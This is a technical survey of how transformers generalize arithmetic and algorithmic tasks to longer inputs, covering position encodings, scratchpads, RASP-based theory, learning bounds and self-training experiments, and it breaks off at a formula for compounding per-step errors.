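To add 653 and 49, you start with the ones column, where 3 + 9 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. The tens column gives 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 6 + 1 = 7, so you write 7. No columns or carries are left, so you stop with the answer 702.

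Let a_i and b_i be the digits in column i, counting from the right, and let c_i be the carry into that column, with c_1 = 0. Then

answer digit i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10,

c_{i+1} = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Neither rule depends on the number of columns. To apply them to sums of any length, a model has to find the two digits that belong to each column, pass the carry along, and stop after the last column. It can fit short sums without a general method for any of these steps.

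Finding the digits to add is difficult because a model receives the numbers in a row, not lined up in columns. Ignoring spaces, the tens digits in 653 + 49 are the second and fifth characters, while in 1653 + 249 they are the third and seventh. A model could learn a separate pairing of positions for every combination of lengths in its training data and have no pairing for the next length up. It could also learn to stop at the length of the longest training example, as the fine-tuned Pythia models seem to have done at the tenth digit.

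Carries allow a subtler shortcut. When the digits are random, a column adds up to 10 or more 45% of the time and produces a carry regardless of the columns to its right. Another 45% of the time, it adds up to 8 or less and never produces a carry. Whether it produces a carry depends on the columns to its right only when it adds up to exactly 9, which happens 10% of the time.

A model could work out each carry from only the three columns to the right, and assume there is no carry when each of those columns adds up to 9. This happens one time in 1,000, and there is in fact a carry in about half of those cases, so the model would get about one digit in 2,000 wrong. It would solve more than 99% of random 10-digit sums and about 95% of random 100-digit sums. But it would answer 5555 + 4445 with 0000 instead of 10000, because the carry from the last column has to pass through three columns that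 each add up to 9. Training on random short sums would do very little to correct this error, and a test on random long sums would barely detect it.

### Changing the format and the positions

Most of the remedies below date from 2023 and 2024. Their results are out of date as a measure of what transformers can do, but they are still the clearest evidence of what goes wrong at lengths not seen in training.

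The oldest and simplest technique is to write the answer backwards, so that the answer to 653 + 49 is written as 207 instead of 702. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every column. In reverse order, the model can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. After writing the tens digit, for example, it can compare the input digits 5 and 4, which add up to 9, with the output digit 0. The mismatch shows that 1 was carried in, which makes the total 10, so 1 must be carried into the hundreds column. The next digit therefore depends on only a few nearby columns, however long the number is.

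Even with reversal, the model still has to find the matching digits. *Index hints* solve this problem by labelling each digit with a letter. With a leading zero for padding, 653 + 49 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9, and the reversed answer is d2c0b7a0. The model can find the tens digits by looking for the letter c, without counting characters. During training, the labels start from a random point in their sequence, so short sums also include the labels used in longer ones.

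Zhou and colleagues tested index hints on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. With reversed answers, most runs reached perfect accuracy once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. With answers in the usual order, the models generalized to longer random sums but failed completely on the long carry chains. These models had apparently learned something like the three-column shortcut. When the team rebalanced the training data so that long carry chains were common, models generalized with answers in the usual order too.

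Another group of remedies changes the position encoding. An ordinary learned encoding has one vector for each position, so training on short inputs may leave the vectors for later positions untrained. Ruoss and colleagues proposed *randomized positions* in 2023, which give a short input increasing but usually non-consecutive position numbers from a much larger range. The model therefore trains on the large position numbers it will need for long inputs. A simpler variant numbers the tokens consecutively from a random starting point.

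Familiar position numbers aren't enough for addition, though. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained models on sums of up to 30 digits, with reversed answers and zero-padding. Models whose position numbers started at a random point did poorly on longer sums, as did models with no position encoding.

Their own method gives digits in the same column the same position number. In their example, 653 + 049 = 2070, the answer is reversed and padded. If the numbering starts at 6, the operands' hundreds, tens and ones digits get positions 6, 7 and 8. The answer's digits, 2, 0, 7 and 0, get positions 8, 7, 6 and 5. To find matching digits, the model now only has to attend to tokens with the same position number.

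A one-layer model trained this way on sums of up to 10 digits was still above 95% accuracy at 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits extended this range to 135 digits, and training on up to 30 extended it to 200, the longest sums the setup allowed. These figures are medians over several runs. Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and coupled positions can add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its internal vectors. The attention patterns in a trained model closely resembled those in the proof.

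Two details qualify the headline result. First, within each run, the team picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so the long sums helped choose the model even though it wasn't trained on them. Second, six-layer models did slightly worse than smaller ones, although they can represent the same solution. Cho and colleagues suspect that the larger models had enough capacity to learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths.

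### Scratchpads that copy and edit

A scratchpad is a chain of thought in a fixed format shown in the training data. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) based their scratchpad on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each line of the scratchpad copies the previous line with a few small edits. For 4324 + 139, the model writes the lines on the left. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark which digits to add next.

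| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| 432e + 13j (1, 3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so the carry is 1 and the answer so far is 3 |
| 43c + 1d (0, 63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, with no carry |
| 4d + b (0, 463) | 3 + 1 = 4, with no carry |
| e + ^ (0, 4463) | 4 plus nothing is 4 |
| 4463 | the finished answer |

The digits to add are always at the end of each number, so the model never has to locate a column. The carry is written down, and the model stops when no digits are left. The rest of the task is mostly copying, so the team used Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding that had already worked well for copying long strings. It restricts some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and gives the others no position information.

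With this combination, a model trained on operands of up to 50 digits got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right, which implies an error in at most about one scratchpad line in 5,000. Multiplication by a one-digit or three-digit number also extended from 50 digits to 100, with 97% accuracy. However, results past the trained length varied a lot with the random seed, and models using the same scratchpad with other position encodings generalized much less to longer problems. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a team led by Yongchao Zhou had already done somewhat better on addition, going from 40 digits to 100, but with formats designed only for addition.

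The table puts the main addition results side by side.

| Method | Longest training sums | Test sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, usual order (2023) | up to 45 digits | 50 digits, longest carries | no generalization |
| Index hints, reversed (2023) | more than 40 digits | 50 digits, longest carries | most runs perfect |
| Position coupling (2024) | 10 digits | 70 digits, random | above 95% |
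| Position coupling (2024) | 30 digits | 200 digits, random | above 95% |
| Turing Program (2024) | 50 digits | 100 digits, random | 98% |

In each case, the researchers supplied part of the algorithm. Index hints and coupled positions mark which digits belong together, padding fixes the length of the answer, and a Turing Program spells out every step. The models still had to learn to apply the steps to longer numbers, which they didn't learn from the ordinary format. But a model that learns to carry out a written method has discovered less than one that works out the method from sums and answers.

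### Programs that a transformer can run

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation for which tasks and formats extrapolate. A transformer with fixed weights can process an input of any length, so its weights act as a kind of program. The researchers asked which programs are short when written for a transformer.

The study used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers do. A RASP program can transform each token separately and can gather information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as an attention layer does. It can't contain a loop, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a more restricted version meant to allow only programs that a transformer can easily learn. A RASP-L program can check whether one position comes before another, or step forward or back by one position, but it can't do other arithmetic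 on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can represent the correct next-token rule for every input length.
2. The rule has a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them while failing on other inputs.

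The idea behind this is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the examples. A model would therefore learn a shortcut instead of the real algorithm if the shortcut is shorter and the training data don't rule it out.

Counting from one number to another satisfies all three conditions. The model mentioned earlier went from counts of 50 numbers to counts of 100, and models trained on counts of 60 or more were almost perfect up to 150, the longest count tested. The training data used numbers from 0 to 155 at every count length, so the models had seen each step from one number to the next, and only the number of consecutive steps was new. The models didn't generalize at all when every training example had the same length, which fits the third condition.

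Finding the most common symbol, copying a string without repeated symbols and sorting also have short RASP-L programs, and models solved longer examples of all three. To copy a string without repeats, a model can search the input for the symbol it just wrote and then write the one that follows. If the string is made of only two symbols, they repeat, so the model has to keep track of exact positions. This task has no short RASP-L program, and the models failed at longer lengths.

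Parity is a good example of a failure that changing the format fixes. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The natural method flips a running answer at each 1, which takes as many steps as there are 1s. A transformer that answers immediately cannot run this loop. Its accuracy was no better than chance on strings five or more tokens past the trained length.

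Zhou and colleagues then added index hints and a scratchpad. For the string 00110, the input is a0b0c1d1e0 and the scratchpad is + c − d +, where + means even and − means odd. The count of 1s starts even, becomes odd at the 1 labelled c and returns to even at the 1 labelled d. The model now needs to make only one flip per token it writes. At length 50, some models trained on strings of up to 30 were perfect, as were all models trained on strings of up to 40.

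A scratchpad can also hurt performance. One scratchpad for finding the most common symbol looks natural to a person but needs a more complicated RASP-L program than the direct answer. Models trained with it learned more slowly and generalized worse, even on the final answer alone. This is probably the best evidence for the conjecture, since it is the opposite of what the common belief that writing out steps helps would imply.

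The conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will generalize. Finding the shortest program for a set of training examples is probably intractable, so it is hard to tell in advance whether the data are varied enough. Failure to find a short program for a task also doesn't prove that none exists.

### Proofs, and how long is long enough

Later theoretical work mostly uses a related language called C-RASP, whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four levels deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 at every point and is 0 at the end. The same program works for any number of brackets.

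Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer that gives the right output on every input up to length n/2. Among those, it picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on complexity, which includes a penalty on attention that depends on position over long distances. If a single idealized transformer, with suitable limits on its use of positions, can do the task at all lengths, then there is some length N_0 such that

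for every n > N_0, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

Tasks with C-RASP programs meet this requirement. The team's experiments largely agreed with the theory about which tasks models would generalize on. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same framework to make predictions about retrieval and copying tasks.

The theorem has two large gaps. Real training doesn't search for the simplest transformer that fits every short input, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the learning model behind these guarantees as idealized. The theorem also gives no value for N_0, the length at which its guarantee starts, so it is little help to someone who has trained a model on 30 digits and wants to know whether it will work on 60.

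Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates of the training length that small transformers need to generalize to longer inputs, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their proofs rest on the idea that a model generalizes once its behaviour on shorter training inputs can simulate its internal behaviour on a long input. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves bounds for restricted C-RASP programs with up to two layers.

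Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, showed that the general problem has no such answer. For every pair of programs up to size c that compute different things, there is a shortest input on which they disagree, and f(c) is the length of the longest such input. A learner that has seen every input up to length f(c) can identify the right program. If it has seen only shorter inputs, two different programs might both fit them all.

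Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on f(c) for C-RASP, even with two layers. They showed how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution. Anyone who could compute a bound could check every input up to that length and learn whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since Matiyasevich's work on Hilbert's tenth problem that no general method can do this.

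For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which include any that run on a real computer, the team did find a bound that is exponential in the size of the program. In the worst case, the learner needs inputs that long. An example suggests why. One program accepts every string, and another accepts only strings with at most a million a's. Writing one million takes only 20 binary digits, so both programs are short, yet they agree on every string of up to a million symbols.

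These are worst cases, and transformers often do better in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes this gap and derives a polynomial bound by measuring the length of inputs after compression, so a block repeated many times counts as short. Most recently, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds that depend on both the number of training examples and their length. More examples identify the target function more reliably, but the longest ones determine how far the model can extrapolate. An older experiment that Yang and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Models trained on 15-digit sums failed on 20-digit sums, whatever their size, but training on 30 digits produced some generalization to 60.

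### State tracking in 2026

Some recent results are less encouraging. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m. For 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with m = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, and the answer is 0. Parity is the same task with m = 2. The task requires state tracking, which means updating a small piece of information at every step.

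The experiments used three kinds of training signal. Under outcome supervision, the model learned only from the final answer, through ordinary supervised training without reinforcement learning. With a chain of thought, it learned to write all the running totals after reading the whole sequence. With an aligned chain of thought, it learned to write each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number.

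At twice the trained length, the transformers stayed near chance under all three. The result for outcome supervision is weak evidence by itself of a failure to generalize, because in most settings the transformers hadn't learned the task at the trained lengths either. The chain-of-thought result is stronger evidence, because the transformers mastered the trained lengths in most settings and still failed at double the length.

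Training with step-by-step supervision made parity much easier to learn within the trained lengths, but it did not produce a procedure that worked at new lengths. For sequences of up to 10 numbers, the transformer needed 549 examples when trained on final answers alone and 198 when trained with a chain of thought. For sequences of up to 20, it never learned from final answers alone but needed only 744 examples with a chain of thought.

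By contrast, recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, were almost always perfect at twice the trained length with aligned running totals. One type, a dense state-space model, was often perfect even when it learned only from final answers. In that case, training on short problems without any worked steps clearly built a procedure for longer ones. But when the recurrent networks had to write the totals after reading the whole sequence, their accuracy also fell to about chance, probably because they couldn't recall all the numbers.

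Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether models use one method for all lengths. Their *sharing factor* is

κ = (examples needed to train a separate model for each length, added together) / (examples needed to train one model for all lengths).

If learning to handle length 5 helps with length 6, κ should be well above 1. For transformers, κ was about 1 or less. With a chain of thought and m = 5, it was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate models combined. Transformers seem to have learned a separate solution for each length, and they failed past the trained length in the same training conditions where sharing between lengths was low.

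This result seems to conflict with the success of transformers that extended parity from 40 symbols to 50, but differences in set-up may explain why. Zhou and colleagues labelled each symbol and shifted training examples around the context so that every position was trained. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a transformer based on GPT-2, an older language model that learns a separate vector for each position, and their chain of thought had no labels. If their training sequences always began at the first position, the vectors for later positions were not usefully trained, and the model would fail at double the length whatever procedure it had. Untrained positions would not explain the low sharing factor, which is calculated from the trained lengths alone.

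### How training itself can erode extrapolation

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a model can lose the ability to work at new lengths during training. The researchers trained transformers with 400 million parameters on passages of 2,000 tokens and tracked their performance on longer ones. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking a model's weights, performance on long inputs peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on a set of long-context tasks, but performance later fell to almost half of that peak.

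Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length. Their remedy is dropout, which sets some of a model's internal values to zero at random during training. Dropout in its usual position changes the average size of the signals that reach the next layer, so that size differs between training and use. Moving the dropout to just before that layer's first calculation removes the difference.

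They tested this on SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters and a trained length of 4,000 tokens. They changed part of its attention to a sliding window, then trained it a little more at the same length. Without dropout, the model couldn't find a fact hidden in 8,000 tokens. With strong dropout in the new place, it found such facts every time in 256,000 tokens, 64 times the trained length. But its score on a broader set of tasks at 4,000 tokens fell from about 83 to 74.

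Finding a hidden fact takes a long input but very little depth, so this result doesn't carry over directly to long addition. The paper's only algorithmic task is copying, tested on Mamba2, a type of recurrent model. At length 150, the model copied 33% of strings exactly with weight decay, 43% without it and 69% with the team's own version of dropout. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou's team found that dropout severely harmed extrapolation in addition. Vasylenko and colleagues blame where dropout is usually placed, but they didn't repeat the addition experiment with their own placement.

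The SmolLM3 result is still relevant to whether post-training builds new procedures. The extra training did not include longer passages, and the model could already find hidden facts at 4,000 tokens. A sudden gain at 64 times the trained length can therefore occur because training made an existing ability less sensitive to length, without building a new procedure.

### What a failure or a success allows us to conclude

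When a model fails on longer problems, it may be missing only one part of the algorithm, or its position encoding may break down. When models with ordinary and coupled position encodings were trained on the same 30-digit sums, only the coupled ones could solve 200-digit sums, so the ordinary models' failure wasn't evidence that transformers can't learn to carry. Before concluding that a model has no general procedure, a researcher would want to see it fail with several position encodings and formats, and at several points in training.

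Success on longer problems can also mislead. The models that wrote their answers in the usual order, with index hints, did well on longer random sums, and only sums with long carry chains showed that they were using a shortcut. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only random sums, those models would have appeared to have learned column addition. Doubling the length of a random sum hardly changes how far a typical carry has to travel. Longer problems are a good test only if the extra length makes the step in doubt more demanding.

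Even a carefully chosen test covers a bounded range, and Yang and colleagues' result means that short programs can agree over a very long range before they differ. Evidence from inside the model can supplement such tests. Zhou and colleagues found signs that their counting models run the simple counting loop, and Cho and colleagues found attention patterns close to those in their proof. Together with success on the hardest carries, such evidence makes a general algorithm much more plausible than accuracy at one longer length does.

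These experiments show that training on short problems can build a procedure that works on longer ones. The models started with random weights, and after training some of them had a method for adding, counting or tracking parity that worked well past the trained length.

The results from small models don't show that fine-tuning a large language model on short sums has the same effect. The small models learned one task, often in a format that made it much easier, while a large model may already have a usable addition procedure from pretraining.

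## Where a fine-tuned model's ability at greater lengths comes from

Short examples may teach a model a method that works at any length, or they may connect the task to mechanisms the model has already learned for other tasks. Researchers can test which is happening by keeping the short examples the same and changing what else the model learns.

### Borrowing length from a related task

*Extrapolation by Association* took this approach with small transformers trained from scratch. Each model learned a main task from short examples and one or two auxiliary tasks from examples twice as long. The tasks came from three families: arithmetic, string manipulation and mazes.

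| Main task | Trained length | Auxiliary task | Trained length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Column sums without carries; positions of the carries | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Reversed subtraction | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 8 digits | Multiplication by a three-digit number, with steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding which character follows a given snippet | 32 characters |
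| Reversing a string and swapping its upper and lower case | 16 characters | Each operation separately | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 points | Shortest path through a maze | 64 points |

In all three families, models trained without the auxiliary tasks failed past the main task's trained length, while the better runs with those tasks often reached about the auxiliary tasks' length. In the carry experiment, accuracy stayed low on sums of more than 32 digits, lengths that no task in the training mix had covered. Transfer was also unstable, with accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rising and falling during training while accuracy on shorter sums held steady, so the result depends partly on when training stops.

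Longer inputs weren't enough by themselves. When the auxiliary task was to copy the first of the two numbers, in the same format as addition, the model's addition didn't improve at new lengths. Reversing strings as an auxiliary task didn't extend copying to new lengths either, although both tasks move characters around. The tasks apparently have to share a quite specific operation, such as finding the next character, which both copying a string and the snippet task require.

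The team also varied both trained lengths between 4 and 256 digits and measured the gap between the two tasks' accuracy curves. The gap was smallest when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. Two tasks trained to the same length would show a small gap even without transfer, so the useful finding is the upper limit. A related task seems able to extend addition to about twice its trained length, but not much further.

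### Why reuse differs from selecting a stored procedure

These experiments are the most direct evidence for reuse because the main task's examples stay the same while its range changes with the auxiliary task. But the model didn't simply select a complete procedure for long addition, because it had never learned one.

The carry experiment shows this. With every number reversed, 58 + 67 = 125 becomes 85 + 76 = 521. Adding without carries gives 510, and the carry task gives 011. Adding these digit by digit gives 521. The model was trained on both auxiliary tasks at 32 digits but on addition itself only up to 16. Models trained on only one auxiliary task did worse, especially when it was the carry task.

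Combining the parts at 32 digits counts as construction under the definition used here, but only a modest kind, because the model had trained at 32 digits on the hardest part of long addition, which is following carries across many columns.

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this idea. If every component works at a given length, and the conditions for combining them hold at that length, then the combined model also works at that length. The theory doesn't guarantee that those conditions hold past the lengths the components were trained on.

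### Evidence from a pretrained model

The small transformers learned all their tasks together, so the experiments had no separate post-training stage. *Extrapolation by Association* therefore also used SmolLM-360M, an open language model pretrained on text and code. It took versions saved between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million of pretraining and fine-tuned them on reversed addition and shortest paths. Later versions did better on problems longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

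SmolLM scored near zero on reversed addition before fine-tuning, and the tokens that named points in the mazes were new to it. The team concludes that pretraining supplied something reusable, even for tasks that look nothing like ordinary text. But SmolLM might already have been able to add long numbers in the usual order, or to succeed occasionally over many tries. Later versions may also learn more from the same fine-tuning.

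Fine-tuning SmolLM on longer, related auxiliary tasks also extended its range on the main task, but again, copying the first number did not. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) notes that research on this kind of transfer is still fairly sparse.

### Do the tasks share attention heads?

The small transformers had 36 attention heads, components that gather information from other tokens in the input. To find out which heads each task relied on, the team replaced one head's output at a time with its average over a batch of examples and measured how much accuracy fell. They also compared the heads' attention patterns on the two tasks.

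For the arithmetic tasks, both comparisons showed more similarity at the points in training where the main task's range was closer to the auxiliary task's. For the string tasks, only the comparison of which heads mattered showed this trend. When the auxiliary task was copying the first number, neither comparison tracked performance.

This fits the idea that the tasks share machinery, but it is only a correlation. The measure may also be misleading, because removing a head can't reduce accuracy that is already zero. If the team measured the drops in accuracy at lengths where addition was failing, no head would have seemed important for addition. As addition improved, removing its important heads would start to lower accuracy, and the two tasks could look more alike for that reason alone.

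A stronger test would disable the heads used for long subtraction and check whether the model then fails at long addition but can still do unrelated tasks. The published head comparisons also cover only the small transformers, so they don't show what SmolLM reused from pretraining.

### Fine-tuning and prompting since 2022

In an early study, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on parity and on short programs that set variables to true or false. The training programs had 3 to 8 lines, and the test programs had up to 19. Models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters all did well at the trained lengths and failed past them.

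The team also trained models on programs with their lines shuffled, so these models couldn't learn to follow the steps in order. On longer programs, they did about as well as models trained on intact programs. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models cues that didn't depend on the order of the steps.

Teaching the models to write out their steps didn't fix the problem. But when the researchers hid every token that the next parity step didn't need, a model trained this way generalized perfectly to longer strings. It could evidently learn the update rule but had trouble finding the right digit among many others.

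Prompting worked better. Given a few worked examples of short coin-flip problems, which state parity in everyday language, the largest LaMDA model could often keep track of up to 20 flips. Its weights hadn't changed, so this ability must have come from pretraining.

Fine-tuning could even interfere with that ability. A model fine-tuned without worked examples in its prompts improved on shorter coin-flip problems but did worse than the original model on the longest. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompts improved performance at both trained and longer lengths. It gave no such advantage on the variable programs or on coin-flip problems in a different format, and the base model did poorly on both. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning extrapolates well here only when the base model already does the task reasonably well, but they leave a rigorous test to later work.

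They also mention that, in early experiments, training from scratch often gave results similar to fine-tuning a pretrained model, at both trained and longer lengths. SmolLM, by contrast, improved steadily with more pretraining. This may be because the parity task has less in common with what a model learns from text than SmolLM's tasks do.

Later teams got better results by making the steps easier to follow. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on reasoning generated by a program that imitates a Turing machine. Each step is very small and explicitly retrieves the data it needs, which addresses the difficulty Anil and colleagues found. Hua and Zhang's team reports better length generalization and attributes it to these features rather than to a humanlike style of reasoning.

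*Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice on other tasks helps a model handle greater lengths. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 76 tasks, at lengths of 1 to 15. Each prompt included a rule, usually as Python code, and the model learned to write out how the rule applied at every step. They then fine-tuned the models on each of 12 new tasks, at lengths of 1 to 5, and tested them up to length 30.

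The 32-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy even at length 30. Models trained only on the new task usually got much worse as length increased. Many of their errors came from repeating a loop too few or too many times, and the first stage of training reduced these errors. Hu and colleagues think the models had learned a general ability to keep count.

At lengths 16 to 30, this model went past the longest related task in either fine-tuning stage, unlike the small transformers that learned addition alongside the carry tasks. However, the rule was in the prompt, so the model had to carry out the procedure but didn't have to discover it. Pretraining may also have included much longer loops.

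### Training in rounds on the model's own answers

A model can also extend its range without longer examples from another task. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a 14-million-parameter transformer and taught it reversed addition from 2 million correct examples of up to 16 digits. One round then works as follows:

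1. The researchers generate 50,000 new problems with 17 digits.
2. The model answers them, and its answers become training labels.
3. The model trains on the old and new examples together, with extra weight on the newest.

The next round uses 18-digit problems, and so on. At no point do the researchers provide correct answers beyond 16 digits.

For harder tasks, the team filtered out answers that were likely to be wrong. One filter discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because a model often drops digits or steps when a problem is too long for it. For the other, the team trained several models from different random starts and kept an answer only if enough of them agreed. Five models averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, but when at least four gave the same answer, that answer was right 93.3% of the time. Neither filter checks answers against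 the correct ones, so a mistake that most of the models share could still get through.

| Task | Longest examples with correct answers | Filter | Length reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | none | 100 digits, almost perfect |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | none | over 120 characters |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | answer length | 70 digits, above 98% |
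| Multiplication with steps | 5 by 5 digits | answer length and agreement | 9 by 9 digits, almost perfect |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | agreement | 30 moves |

A faster schedule reached 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But the team used test accuracy to choose which lengths to add, and measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

"Trained length" is ambiguous in these results. The examples known to be correct stop at 16 digits, but the model also trains on its own answers to longer sums. By the time it adds 100-digit numbers, it has already trained on its answers to 99-digit sums, so it extrapolates only a little in each round.

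Errors can build up from round to round. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*: wrong answers at one length make the model less accurate at the next, which gives it worse labels to learn from. If the share of wrong labels starts at e_0 and is multiplied by g in each round, then after r rounds it is

e_r = e_0 g^r.

Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong at first and that share grows by 3% per round, about 1.2% are wrong at the end. If it grows by 10% per round, every label is wrong after about 73 rounds. Real errors don't grow this regularly, but the example shows why a small difference in label quality can matter so much. Without a filter, addition in the usual order collapsed within a few rounds.

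The researchers also added errors deliberately. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one did more damage than completely random answers, perhaps because they are closer to a pattern the model could learn. After 20 rounds, the model could tolerate more errors than after 5. It tended to memorise its own mistakes but could still learn to solve longer problems.

The method also has some theoretical support. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one artificial reasoning task, a transformer can double the length of the problems it solves with each stage of training on its own answers. The number of available variables sets the maximum length.

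### When the model's own answers aren't good enough

Training a model on its own full answers doesn't always work. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with sums of 3 to 7 digits and increased the length by two digits per round. This direct self-training brought little or no improvement in addition.

The team then built labels from shorter answers. If the model answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, a program can join these into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. Training on these labels extended addition to 23 digits. Joining gives a wrong label when a carry crosses the boundary between blocks, so the team filtered out those cases. The model still learned to solve sums with such carries, possibly because its training data included carries within blocks.

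Another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, shows a limit of this approach. When two strings are joined, a run can cross the boundary and become longer than any run in either part. The program that built the labels compared only the longest run in each part and picked the longer one, so strings with a longer crossing run never got correct labels. Accuracy approached zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

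Shin and colleagues also used composed labels to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on chains of five string operations. Without this preparation, the model never produced a correct solution and so never earned a reward. After brief fine-tuning on the composed labels, only 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

### What selection and construction predict

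On the strict selection view, practising long subtraction shouldn't extend a model's range on addition, because its stored addition procedure already has a fixed range. If the model instead builds addition from parts, its range should depend on the lengths at which those parts work. The results from both the small transformers and SmolLM fit the second prediction better. A defender of selection could reply that long subtraction prompted SmolLM to use an addition procedure it already had, but would then need to explain why copying from equally long inputs didn't do the same.

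When a model is trained in rounds, strict selection predicts that its range will stop growing at the length where the starting model's procedure fails, however many rounds are run. Construction allows the range to keep growing as long as the labels are mostly right. The small transformer's progress from 16 to 100 digits fits construction, although the model may have kept the same rule for adding a column and learned to apply it to more columns.

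Lee and colleagues also trained Llama models in rounds, at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and these extended their range faster than the small transformer did. This may be because pretraining gave them useful parts of a procedure for long addition, or the complete procedure. We can't tell which without knowing the longest numbers the original Llamas could add with their best method.

### The missing experiment

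A better test would use a pretraining corpus whose longest example of the procedure is known. Researchers could pretrain three copies of a model on text that differs only in the length of its longest sums, which would be 10, 20 or 40 digits. They would then fine-tune each copy on the same sums of up to 5 digits and find the length at which it starts to fail.

| Source of the ability | Expected point of failure |
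|---|---|
| A complete addition procedure from pretraining | Near 10, 20 and 40 digits |
| A procedure learned from the short sums | About the same length in all three copies |
| Parts learned from related tasks | Near the limit of the related tasks, even without any sums in pretraining |

To test the last possibility, the researchers would need another copy of the model whose pretraining included long subtraction but no addition. They could also train each copy in rounds on its own answers to see whether it improves beyond its pretraining limit.

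Some existing experiments come close to answering this question. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* controls the number of operations in its pretraining problems. The same setup could answer the question if the limit on operations in pretraining varied while the post-training problems stayed short. The experiment with the invented rewrite grammar also used a known pretraining corpus, but its harder problems didn't require more steps.

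*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) controlled which sequence lengths a model saw in a small-scale experiment. A model that had learned from sequences of 5 and 6 characters got 0% of 7-character sequences exactly right, and GRPO didn't improve this if the model had no earlier exposure to that length. In that case GRPO had no correct answers to reinforce, so the result is weak evidence about supervised fine-tuning. The small transformer in Lee and colleagues' experiment could solve many 17-digit sums before it trained on any, which is why its own answers were useful for training.

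The full experiment would be hard to run on ordinary text because long sums also appear in invoices, tables and program output, and the researchers would have to find nearly all of them. An artificial corpus would be much easier to control, but it might leave out the parts a language model normally picks up from text.

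## What a longer problem demands that a short one does not

A model that solves longer problems after post-training may have a new procedure, or it may just make fewer mistakes with its old one. To tell which, we need to know what made the longer problems hard.

A longer problem often repeats the same step more times, as a 20-digit sum repeats the column rule. A longer solution also makes the model read more of its own output, where mistakes can lead to more mistakes. If repetition is the only difficulty, a model can solve longer problems just by making fewer mistakes. Other long problems have a new structure, so repeating the steps that solve a short one isn't enough.

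### How small errors add up

Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of solving the problem is

P(n) = p^n.

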